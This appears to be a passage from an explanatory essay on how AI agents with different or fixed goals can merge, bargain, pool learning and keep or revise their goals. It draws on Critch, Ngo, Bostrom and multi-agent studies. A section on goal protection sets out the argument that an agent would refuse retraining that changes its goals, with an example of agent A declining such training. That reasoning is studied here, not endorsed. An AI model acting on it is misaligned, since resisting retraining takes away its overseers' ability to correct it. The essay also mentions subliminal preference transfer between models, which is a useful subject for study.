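Harsanyi's theorem requires the members to assign the same probabilities to events. Critch drops this condition and asks how a machine should act on behalf of two players whose beliefs and goals both differ.

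Critch also gives an example in which a robot looks at a cake and then divides it between two players, A and B. Each player's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. A is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, while B is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each player gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to A when it sees red and to B when it sees green, each player expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

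A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. With equal weights, giving each player half the cake scores 20 and giving either player the whole cake scores 15, so the robot always cuts it in half. If A has more than two-thirds of the weight, the robot always gives A the whole cake. Critch proves that with any fixed weights, at least one player does worse than with the bet. The merged AI that Dai proposed in 2008 has the same flaw, because it would average its makers' beliefs as well as their utility functions and then keep the weights fixed.

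Critch shows that a Pareto optimal machine must do two things. It has to use each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player. It also has to multiply each player's weight by the probability that the player's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. After an observation *o*, A's new share of the weight is:

*w*<sub>A</sub>′ = *w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) / (*w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) + *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*))

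Suppose A and B merge with equal weights. A gives a probability of 0.8 that the river will flood this spring, and B gives 0.4. If the river floods, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so A has two-thirds of the total and B has one-third. If it doesn't flood, A has a quarter and B has three-quarters. Both can favor this arrangement in advance, because each expects, by its own probabilities, to end up with about 58% of the weight on average.

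The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Critch explains the match by imagining a hidden coin that settles both how the world works and whose goal counts. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's utility matters, and if it lands tails, the same is true of B. A Pareto optimal machine acts as if it were learning how the coin landed, and the weights are its confidence in each side. This lets standard results about single agents apply to the pair. If A and B have the same beliefs, no observation can favour either side, so the weights stay the same and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

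A group's priorities can change with experience even when its members' preferences don't. After the flood, the merged agent spends less on trees and more on people, but A's utility function still covers only the people and B's only the forest. Both agents agreed to this shift before it happened, though to an observer it might look as if experience had changed the merged agent's values. Critch suggests that something similar may happen within a person. If someone's mind roughly combines several outlooks, a shift towards the one that has predicted events best might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

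This rule can greatly reduce the weight of a member that predicts badly. After ten observations with the same probabilities, A would have 1,024 times B's weight, and B would want to renegotiate. Predicting floods correctly doesn't make A's goal any better. The weights shift only because both agents expected to gain from betting on their different predictions.

The result also assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A should want to learn from B before betting against it, and might give up some weight in exchange for the information. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, since a machine that ignores B completely is still Pareto optimal.

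### Coalitional agency

Ngo proposes that instead of merging, the members bargain over how they will make decisions. A and B can't foresee every choice they will face, so they can't agree in advance on an outcome for each one. A good procedure would still work in situations they hadn't foreseen. Ngo wants it to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly.

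A familiar example is to let one agent cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The cutter can guarantee itself half by its own measure, and the chooser gets at least half by its own. Neither has to reveal its utility function or trust the other. But this procedure can waste a lot. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, which is all A wants, and half is vanilla, which is all B wants. If A cuts without knowing B's tastes, it can guarantee itself half the chocolate by putting half of each flavour in each piece. Both agents then get half of what they could have had.

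In Ngo's fuller sketch, members bet on facts in a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out their plans and vote on values. In the vote, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose members A and B have half the votes each, and each has a favourite option that is worth 10 to that member and nothing to the other. Both expect 5 from the vote, so they should switch to any compromise worth 6 to each. Ngo takes Critch's result as support for using markets, because traders also gain influence when their predictions come true.

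Ngo calls this idea *coalitional agency* and applies it to single minds as well as groups. His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. This is a bold assumption, since people still debate whether even whole AI systems understand their situation. The essay also assumes that the agent wants to make its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this wish and its other goals affects how they develop. But training may change a neural network regardless of any bargain among its goals. Ngo expects AIs will eventually be able to influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data.

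Ngo also assumes that outside pressures don't dominate the agent's behaviour, although they affect which goals have bargaining power and how easily those goals can make binding agreements. It is unclear what would make an agreement inside one mind binding, because a later version of the agent may find that an old promise works against its interests and break it. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent which breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep its current ones.

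He describes the theory as speculative and vague, and nobody has proved that utility maximisers would reach the procedures he sketches by bargaining. One commenter thought that incentive compatibility added very little, because any procedure is incentive-compatible if you count its members' strategic choices as part of it. Another worried that conflict between imperfect agents is hard to predict, so it would be difficult to show that a coalition's goals were stable, which would be a drawback for anyone trying to build a safe AI.

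*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) works out a small part of the mathematics. It gives each agent a set of probabilities and a separate measure of welfare. The group's probabilities come from a *logarithmic pool*, which raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An agent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

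Suppose agent A gives a new clinic a probability of 0.45, a new wood 0.1 and a clean river 0.45, while agent B gives them 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Pooling these with equal weights raises the probability of a clean river to about 0.51, because pooling gives more weight to outcomes that both agents think likely. If both agents want only a clean river, both benefit from joining. But a higher probability doesn't itself make the river cleaner, so this measure of benefit makes sense only if the probabilities also describe what the group will bring about.

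### Group agents and markets

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group counts as an agent in its own right. They describe an agent as something that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on that picture to achieve those goals. A group can do this if it organises itself so that its judgements are consistent, which majority voting on each question doesn't guarantee.

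Suppose A, B and a third agent, C, agree to open the valley's floodgates if and only if heavy rain is coming and the gates are sound.

| | Is heavy rain coming? | Are the gates sound? | Open the gates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | yes | yes | yes |
| **B** | yes | no | no |
| **C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that majority voting shares this problem with every rule that treats all members alike and decides every question in the same way. For some combinations of consistent individual answers, any such rule gives the group an incomplete or inconsistent set of answers.

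The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and then drawing the conclusion. It would open the gates, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit argue that this shows a group agent can hold a view that most of its members reject, so you can't always work out what it thinks by polling its members on each question. However, the procedure doesn't guarantee that members vote honestly. B thinks the gates should stay shut, and can keep them shut by voting that no rain is coming.

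A market behaves like a single agent in some ways, even though it has no vote or merged utility function. For example, if its prices are consistent, nobody can make a sure profit from a series of trades that ends with the good they started with. AI theorists disagree about whether this makes the market a utility maximiser.

Skeptics point to gains that a market can miss. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. The first would take one truck from A and give B two sacks of seed. The second would give A three trucks and take two sacks from B. If the market accepted both, A would have two more trucks and B would have lost nothing. But A refuses the first offer and B refuses the second, so the market accepts neither. A single agent that owned all the trucks and seed would have accepted both.

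Those who think capable agents combine into a larger agent reply that A and B would notice the missed gain. They could accept both offers and have A pass one truck to B, so that each gains one truck. They could also benefit without side payments by agreeing in advance. Suppose only one offer will come, and it is equally likely to give A a huge gain and B a tiny loss, or the reverse. Both can expect to do better if they promise now to accept whichever offer arrives.

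The doubters accept some of this for very capable agents, but say many real systems don't work that way. Organs competing for energy in a body don't make side deals, and traders in real markets often can't coordinate well enough to make them. The other side largely agrees about existing markets. It also accepts that the members' utility functions can't settle everything, since they have no common scale, and that agents need some shared idea of a fair deal.

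The two sides also describe the effects of wealth differently. If A owns nearly everything, A's preferences determine whether the market accepts a large offer, and the decision might be different if B were rich instead. The doubters take this as evidence that a market has no single set of preferences over goods. Their opponents say it has preferences over who gets which goods, information that a list of total holdings leaves out. Either way, if A's wealth passes to B, the market will start to favour the forest, even though A's and B's goals have not changed.

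## Learning together without changing goals

Agents with fixed goals can still learn, and if one can pass on what it learns, the others don't have to repeat the work.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this kind of progress "memetic", after "meme", a unit of culture that spreads by copying. Their account covers any data that an agent can reuse or give to another agent to save thinking later, including proofs, software tools, simulators and rough notes. If a proof takes 1,000 hours to find and one hour to read, the next hundred agents that need it save almost 100,000 hours in total. Agents can read the proof when they need it, or developers can train the next model on it. Genewein and colleagues think culture could eventually spread much faster among AI systems than among people, who have to compress what they know into speech and writing.

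AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, shows how learning can work with a fixed goal. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them and often finds a better one. The network is then trained to predict the search's choice, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero became superhuman this way without any change to its design or its goal of winning.

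A group that accumulates knowledge also needs a way to discard its mistakes, which is easier in games because they have clear winners. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. They list the shortage of fast, reliable ways to judge results as a possible obstacle to progress.

### Training on pooled experience

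Copies of a neural network can share what they learn without putting it into words. In training, a network calculates a list of small changes to its weights, called the gradient, that would reduce its error. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can average their gradients. If one copy's gradient would raise a weight by 0.03 and another's would lower it by 0.01, both copies raise it by 0.01. Each has then learned from the other's experience, and they are still identical.

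People disagree about whether this would work for copies that have trained apart for a long time. Optimists point out that developers already train large models by combining updates from thousands of processors, many of which use slightly outdated weights. They imagine millions of copies at work, each sending a few kilobytes of text to a central trainer whenever it meets something new or difficult. The trainer learns from these reports and sends out small updates often enough that hardly any copy is more than a few hours behind. Critics reply that the processors in a normal training run all draw on the same mix of data. If one copy trains only on DNA sequences and another only on computer code, their weights stop matching, and an update that helps one may not help the other. The optimists answer that copies trained on the same kind of data could still share updates with each other.

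If copies of a network train separately and average their weights only at the end, the result can be wrong even when every copy is right. For example, a toy network multiplies two weights, both starting at 1, and should output 4. One copy raises the first weight to 4, and another raises the second weight to 4. Both copies now output 4, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If the copies instead average after every small step, both weights rise together until they reach 2 × 2 = 4. Separately trained copies of a large network may happen to find compatible solutions, but they aren't guaranteed to.

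Keeping the agents in sync may also have a drawback. A network of limited size tends to learn the most common patterns first, so one that trains on everything could miss rare facts about DNA that a specialist network would learn. The optimists doubt that this matters much.

Copies can also train on recordings of each other's experience, but a recording may leave out the reason for an action. Suppose A drives over the pass only after hearing by radio that the road is clear, but the recordings leave out the radio messages. In the recordings, the road is nearly always clear when A sets out, so a copy that learns from them may take its own decision to drive as evidence that the road is clear. Genewein and colleagues warn of this kind of self-delusion in systems that learn to act from other agents' data.

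Training one model on another's output can pass on preferences as well as knowledge. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model with a strong preference for cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers picked up the preference. The paper argues that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and was strongest when that set was neither very small nor very large. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

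Later work suggests that the effect doesn't need closely matched models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences passed between models that had started from different weights and seen their training data in a different order. Preferences also passed in both directions between a model with 160 million weights and one with 410 million. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested thirty favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference could also make the student more likely to give related answers, so the student may not end up with exactly the teacher's trait.

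These results show that training on another agent's output can transfer more than facts. They don't show that goals spread this way, because a favourite colour is very different from a terminal goal. Copies whose goals are stored in their trained weights would have no protection from such transfer, though if they average their gradients, they would at least all change together.

### Hundreds of units under one network

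In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play Lux, a strategy game for two teams. Each team starts with one worker and one city tile on a square grid 12 to 32 squares wide. Workers gather fuel and build more city tiles, which build more workers. At night, workers and tiles that run out of fuel vanish. The team with more tiles after 360 turns wins. A team can have 1,000 units on the largest maps, and the researchers saw as many as 2,000 units acting at once.

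Coordination spread as training went on. The units first learned to move, gather fuel and build, but they built more tiles than they could fuel, and whole cities collapsed. After about 5 million games, dozens of units in the same area began to work together. They built tiles in blocks to save fuel and in long walls to keep opponents out. Workers also formed diagonal rows that advanced and retreated together, and when a worker died, another nearby filled the gap. Later, hundreds of units followed strategies that covered the whole map. They spared the trees, the only fuel source that grows back, and sometimes collected more than five times the wood the map started with. Just before the end of a game, they cut the trees down and built as many tiles as they could.

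The reward changed during training. The researchers first rewarded basic skills, such as building workers and collecting fuel. They then rewarded only the final result, using the square root of the winning margin, so winning by nine tiles earned 3 and winning by one tile earned 1. Finally, every win earned 1 and every loss earned −1. The table shows how often the network beat the winner of an earlier public competition after training with different combinations of these rewards.

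| Rewards used in training | Games won |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | about 0% |
| Basic skills only | about 50% |
| Basic skills, then win or loss | about 70% |
| Basic skills, then margin | 85% |
| All three in turn | over 90% |

This study therefore doesn't show coordination growing under one fixed reward. The world utility, winning the game, stayed constant, but the network learned almost nothing when that was its only reward. An agent that already wanted to win and understood the game could have treated fuel as an instrumental goal. This network began with no understanding of the game, so the researchers had to guide its learning by changing what they rewarded, much as Wolpert and Tumer's program revised its leaders' private utilities.

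It is also doubtful whether the units were separate agents. A single network saw the whole map and chose every unit's action. It applied the same weights at every square, so what it learned in one corner applied everywhere. Chen and colleagues chose this design to avoid assigning credit to individual units, and it won 98% of games against a version in which the units decided separately. The study is good evidence for pooled learning but weaker evidence about groups of separate agents.

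### Written records and tools

Agents that don't share weights can still share text and software. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much knowledge survives being written down. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each attempt, or "life", earned a score from 0 to 5, and the starting position changed each time, so only the rules were worth passing on. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space in principle, because the designer had stated each game's rules within the same limit.

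All six models learned less in the relay, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a lone agent gained from experience. For most models, the relay got about as far in eight generations as the lone agent did in four lives. Liu then varied what the writers and players could see. The table gives average scores over the last four lives for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten games where its relay lost the most.

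| How knowledge passed on | Score |
|---|---|
| Notes written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Notes of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| Full record instead of notes | 4.29 |
| One agent played every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through it, so changing agents caused no loss. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Liu attributes this to some rules becoming clear only after several lives. An agent that doesn't yet see why an observation matters leaves it out of its summary, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes kept 89% of correct facts from one generation to the next, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. Asking for evidence or a tidier format hardly helped. A group would do better to keep its raw records and write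 each new summary from them.

An earlier chain, in *Language and Experience* (2025), had better results. Ten generations of agents passed messages about ten games, and performance rose in every game they hadn't mastered from the start. In two games, though, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, partly because a message recommending one strategy could steer players away from trying another.

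Shared records can help agents with different experience. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent. The agents pooled advice on how to do tasks, but looked up what a user wanted only in that user's own records. On a web-navigation test, pooling raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. The gain vanished when agents already had their own experience of nearly all the websites. Editing the pool also helped in one coding test, where agents scored 69.3 with an edited pool of 40 entries and 62.7 with a pool that only grew, reaching 462 entries.

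Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences. Average success was lower for every model than with pooled advice alone, and some agents applied the wrong user's preferences even though labels showed whose they were and the instructions forbade it. These preferences were facts about users, so the agents' own goals hadn't necessarily changed. But an agent that reads records can serve someone else's wishes by mistake. A group that wants to share knowledge without sharing goals should keep information, such as how to dig a well, separate from requests, such as a request to dig one in a particular place.

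Records can also pass between different kinds of systems. *EpiCon* (2026) reports that a shared memory raised average scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points in four combinations of model and software. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them to new agents. This comes close to the test for accumulated knowledge, because some of the new agents couldn't have constructed the languages alone.

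Agents sometimes start keeping records without detailed instructions. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no memory between turns except messages and a text store that steadily decayed. The agents divided up roles, found ways to preserve their records and built up shared myths. But *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society, found that having many intelligent, creative agents wasn't enough for lasting progress. Agents built on earlier work when pressure from their surroundings, limits on their thinking and shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped accumulating knowledge.

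### Imitation

An agent can also learn by watching others, without seeing their notes or weights. It can copy their behaviour but has to guess the reasons for it. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), agents learned partly by observing the previous generation. The researchers gradually reduced the chance of seeing a predecessor, so each generation had to become capable on its own.

Agents can also favour the behaviour of whoever does best, but the results vary. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to help each other. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 showed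 no reliable increase. The design couldn't rule out that the models tended to write more generous or less generous strategies each time, regardless of which strategies had succeeded before.

Imitation can spread goals if agents copy too much. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users with AI assistants. Users who did worse copied those who did better, including their choice of model and the general direction they gave it. A population of assistants can therefore change its aims because users replace or redirect its members, even if no assistant would change its aims by itself.

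An agent with a fixed goal has to judge success by that goal. B might copy A's way of digging wells because its forest needs water too, but if it copied everything that made A rich, it might start felling trees. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a safer arrangement, in which language-model agents learn from the outcomes they observe, propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. Agents can follow a winning rule without coming to value it for its own sake.

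### When learning changes the concepts in a goal

Learning might also change the goals agents already have. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo argues that an agent can keep a goal unchanged only if it keeps thinking in the same concepts. Goals and beliefs use the same concepts, and learning about the world changes those concepts.

Ngo describes a medieval theist whose highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven and not hell. The theist becomes smarter and realises that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. Ngo thinks they should either drop the goal or adapt it in a reasonable way, such as by trying to avoid torture while alive. If the goal were totally fixed, the theist would have to act on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God did exist.

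A calculation of expected utility shows how strange this would be. Suppose heaven has a utility of 1, hell 0 and every outcome without souls 0.5. The theist now gives souls one chance in a million of existing, and thinks that a pilgrimage would raise a soul's chance of heaven from 40% to 60%. The pilgrimage adds 0.2 × 0.000001 to expected utility. Since all outcomes without souls have the same utility, the theist should go even if it ruins them. This is consistent and the utility function is fixed, but the theist has to maintain an outdated picture of the world to make sense of their own goal. This tension is part of Ngo's case for treating an agent as a coalition ("Groups whose members have different fixed goals").

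One reply is that an agent can carry its utility function over to a better model. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called the underlying problem an "ontological crisis", an ontology being the set of things that a model treats as real. He looked for a mapping between the old model's states and the new one's, chosen so that the two models agree as closely as possible about how the world behaves. The new states can then inherit their utilities from the old:

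*u*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *P*(*t* | *s*) *u*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)

Here *s* is a state in the new model, *t* runs over the states in the old one, and *P*(*t* | *s*) is how strongly *s* corresponds to *t*. Suppose A's old model classes each person as either "well", with utility 1, or "ill", with utility 0. A then learns that some people carry an infection without symptoms. If the mapping matches carriers to "well" with weight 0.7 and to "ill" with weight 0.3, a carrier gets utility 0.7. The method works best when new concepts refine old ones. It doesn't help the theist much, because nothing in the new model behaves like a soul.

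The AI researcher John Wentworth has argued that people's values concern latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they infer but can't observe directly. Health is a latent variable for A, which sees only temperatures and test results. A better theory of disease changes A's estimate of who is healthy, but A can still want people to be healthy. On this view, a utility function can apply to whatever the agent's best model contains, as long as something in that model corresponds to the old variable. Wentworth treats finding that correspondence as an open problem, so his account explains how a goal could survive learning but doesn't show that it always will.

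Translating a goal also differs from replacing it. When A decides how much carriers count, it extends its goal to a case the old concepts didn't cover. If A began to care less about the sick without learning anything new about them, its preferences would have changed. The theist is harder to classify. If they feared hell because it would hurt, their terminal goal was to avoid suffering, and avoiding torture on earth follows from it. If they wanted heaven for its own sake, their old goal gave no weight to torture on earth, and the new goal replaces it.

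Whether a translation leaves the utility function fixed depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the world, the function stays fixed and the agent has only corrected its beliefs about which state is which. If outcomes are descriptions in the agent's own concepts, new concepts require a new utility function. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest against agents that store their goals as descriptions, which may well include neural networks.

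### Different translations of one goal

Members of a group can start with the same goal and translate it differently. Suppose one copy of A counts a carrier as 0.9 of a healthy person and another as 0.2, and they have enough medicine to cure either 30 carriers or 10 sick people. Curing the sick people is worth 10 to both copies. Curing the carriers is worth 30 × 0.1 = 3 to the first copy and 30 × 0.8 = 24 to the second, so the first would cure the sick people and the second would cure the carriers.

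Sharing observations won't help, because the copies already agree about every fact. Both translations also match the old goal in every case it covered. The copies could ask whoever designed them, if that person is available and has a view about carriers. They could also bargain as if they had different goals, or average their translations. An average of 0.55 makes curing the carriers worth 13.5, so they would treat the carriers. Averaging would settle the dispute, but it wouldn't show that the original goal implies 0.55.

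How a group learns affects how often this happens. Copies that frequently average their gradients acquire new concepts together, so they will probably translate the goal in similar ways, even if they all get it wrong. Copies that exchange only notes can develop their own concepts on the job, as the ones in the clinic and on the roads did ("Copies that share one goal"). The group's specialists may need those differences to do good work.

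Copies might avoid the dispute by agreeing on a method of translation before they separate, while their identical goals and concepts give them all the same reasons to accept it. But they would have to describe the method in their old concepts, without knowing which new ones they would need. A method like de Blanc's can also find two mappings that fit equally well.

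## Whether changing preferences makes groups work better

Agents with fixed goals can trade, take different roles and learn from each other. But some people think a good group needs members whose goals can change, as people's often do when they join a team or a profession. An artificial agent that could choose would usually have a reason to refuse such a change.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

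The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the standard argument for stable goals. Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

Suppose A, which looks after the valley's people, could take training that would make it care only about the forest. It expects to prevent 50 illnesses over the next ten years if it keeps its goal, and five if it takes the training. A decides using its current utility function, so it refuses. Its later self would value the forest, but that doesn't affect the decision because A currently gives trees no value.

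A wants to maximize the sum of *u*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) over all future times, where *u*<sub>0</sub> is its present utility function and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*. An agent that instead judged each state by the utility function it would have at that time, *u*<sub>t</sub>, would want to give itself a very easy goal, such as wanting the sun to rise. An agent that planned only one step ahead might not protect its goal, because the harm from losing it would come later.

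Bostrom thinks that software agents may care more about keeping their goals than about surviving. If A can copy itself, it loses little when one copy shuts down, as long as another agent goes on looking after the people. He also describes reasons an agent might change its goals. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or it may delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. It may also change its goals because other agents may treat it differently depending on what it wants.

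In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for stability. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards the goals you have, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your goals for good reasons. The argument relies only on means-rationality, and they claim an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality.

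Suppose A wants to dig a well, which takes two days. It digs on Monday, abandons the goal that night and does nothing on Tuesday. By Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so according to Southan and colleagues, A never fails to take a step required by a goal that it has. They say that dropping a goal wouldn't be irrational in this sense, but they don't predict that agents will do it.

Critics reply that A makes its mistake on Monday night. It still wants the well then, and it can get the well only if it keeps the goal, so choosing to drop the goal is a failure of means-rationality like any other. Defenders of the timing problem answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to cause its own failure at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. But an agent can be irrational before it fails, like someone who wants to catch a morning train and throws away the ticket the night before.

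The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a goal. If a goal is an intention that applies only while the agent holds it, the timing problem is real. But a utility function, in the sense used here, ranks whole outcomes, including what happens after the agent changes. On Monday night, A therefore ranks the outcome without a well as worse, whatever it will think on Tuesday. So the argument for stability holds for agents that plan ahead with such a function.

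### Whether capable agents have fixed goals

This argument explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why a capable agent would have one. People became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals change over their lives, often with their approval. Their abilities, such as planning or guessing what others think, seem to be useful for many different aims. The same person can plan a chess attack and a funeral without pursuing a single goal in both. If AI can be capable in the same way, it might be open to persuasion, as people are.

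One answer is that changing goals tend to become stable. An agent that wants the marsh drained on odd days and flooded on even days spends every day undoing the previous day's work. On any given day it would like to stop switching, but would prefer to keep that day's goal. Its odd-day and even-day selves could compromise, just as two agents fighting over the marsh could, perhaps by draining half of it for good. An agent that stops switching wastes less effort and has more influence on the future, so more powerful agents might tend to have more stable goals.

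That tendency may be weak, though. People have long had good reasons to make their goals consistent, and most have made little progress. What an AI system learns also depends heavily on its training data, which could matter more than any general tendency towards a single goal.

Another answer is that goals do change, and that this can serve the goals an agent already has. On this view, training gives a system many values that apply in different situations, but none of them covers some new situations. A person with ordinary values about kindness and theft may not know which of two charities to support. They might adopt a broader principle, such as doing the most good, then limit it where it conflicts with what they already cared about. Their old values give them a reason to adopt the principle because it handles cases those values can't.

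Something similar happens in Bostrom's explanation of why people seem happy to let their values drift. He suggests that they often don't know exactly what their final goals are. A person who adopts a principle for charity may be finding out what they wanted all along, which would be a change in belief, or they may be adding a new final goal. The two look alike from outside, and the same difficulty comes up when new concepts change how an agent understands its goal ("Learning together without changing goals").

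People have general ability even though their goals change, so general ability doesn't require a fixed goal. But this doesn't show that changing goals caused their ability, or that groups of people would do worse if their members' goals stayed fixed. Asking which preferences do well in a group helps to test those claims.

### Preferences under selection

Economists and biologists have studied this with models of *preference evolution*. Each agent acts to maximise its subjective utility, but its number of successors depends on its material payoffs, such as food or money. An agent can therefore want things that bring it no material gain, and selection determines whether agents with the same preferences become more common.

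In the battery game, an egoist wants only batteries, so it always defects. Suppose a *reciprocator* also wants batteries, but loses 3 points of utility if it defects against a partner who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator still gets it 5 batteries, but its utility is only 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 battery by defecting and none by cooperating, so it defects too.

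The table shows how many batteries each agent gets when all agents can see each other's preferences, and when preferences are hidden and reciprocators assume the best of strangers.

| Pair | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two reciprocators | 3 each | 3 each |
| Reciprocator and egoist | 1 each | 0 for the reciprocator, 5 for the egoist |
| Two egoists | 1 each | 1 each |

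When preferences are visible, even a small number of reciprocators can spread. If they make up a tenth of the population and meet others at random, they average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 batteries, and egoists average 1. (Two reciprocators could also get stuck defecting, each because it expects the other to, but they both prefer cooperation and can see that they do.)

When preferences are hidden, an impostor among reciprocators gets 5 batteries from each of them while they get 3 from each other, so impostors multiply. If a share *q* of the population are reciprocators who cooperate, a reciprocator values cooperating at 3*q* and defecting at 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Once *q* drops below a half, the remaining reciprocators prefer to defect, so they behave exactly like egoists even though their preferences haven't changed, and everyone gets 1.

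According to Dridi and Akçay (2016) in *Learning to cooperate*, the main result of the field is that preferences that take others into account can be evolutionarily stable if players can observe each other's utility functions before they act, but otherwise selection leads to preferences that match the material payoffs. They credit this result to Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007).

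Real agents will usually have some ability to detect each other's preferences. If reciprocators recognise an impostor with probability *d* and then defect against it, the impostor averages 5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d* batteries. That is less than 3 if they recognise it more than half the time. Reciprocators need to detect impostors more reliably when exploiting a cooperator brings more. If it brought 11 batteries, they would need to recognise more than 80% of impostors.

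Animals can learn about each other's preferences by meeting repeatedly. In Dridi and Akçay's model, pairs play a prisoner's dilemma many times and learn by trial and error. Each individual inherits a value for how rewarding or punishing each of the four outcomes feels, and it repeats actions that feel rewarding. A pair can settle on an outcome only if both members find it rewarding, so a player that finds being exploited painful won't keep being exploited, even if its partner finds that outcome very rewarding.

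The rewards that tended to be stable made mutual cooperation feel good and being exploited feel bad. Purely generous rewards evolved only under special conditions. Selfish rewards that always led agents to learn to defect also succeeded, which fits the mix of preferences people show in experiments.

Each individual in these models inherits its preferences and keeps them for life, even when it learns to act differently. The population changes because individuals with some preferences leave more successors than others. A designer who wanted the benefits could give agents the reciprocator's utility function from the start and never change it. Preference evolution is therefore good evidence that some preferences make groups work better than others, and that it matters who can see an agent's preferences. It supports letting agents' preferences change during their lives only if the designer can't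 tell in advance which ones the group will need.

### Generosity that depends on the partner

The kind of concern agents have for others also matters. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, modelled agents with an inherited altruistic trait, *δ*, between 0 and 1. Each agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of *δ* and its own a weight of 1 − *δ*, as in Almeida's model of partly impartial players. Partners can see each other's traits and play an equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs. Their success depends only on the material payoffs.

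Salahshour and Couzin used the battery game's payoffs but varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The table shows how agents with different traits would behave if that reward were 3, as in the battery game, or 4.5.

| Weight on the partner (*δ*) | Mutual cooperation pays 3 | Mutual cooperation pays 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | always defects | always defects |
| 0.15 | always defects | does what its partner does |
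| 0.3 | does the opposite of its partner | always cooperates |
| 0.5 | always cooperates | always cooperates |

At a reward of 4.5, an agent with a trait of 0.15 is generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector, which makes it worth cooperating with. At a reward of 3, no amount of altruism has that effect. An agent that cares enough about others to give up the 5 batteries it would get by exploiting a cooperator also cares enough to cooperate with a defector, since that gives the defector 5.

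In simulations of 10,000 agents that all started out selfish, cooperation evolved only when the reward was above 4, so it would not have evolved in the battery game. The reciprocators described earlier do cooperate there, because they dislike exploiting a cooperator and have no wish to enrich a defector. Adding general kindness to an agent's utility function could fail in cases where a more selective preference would produce cooperation.

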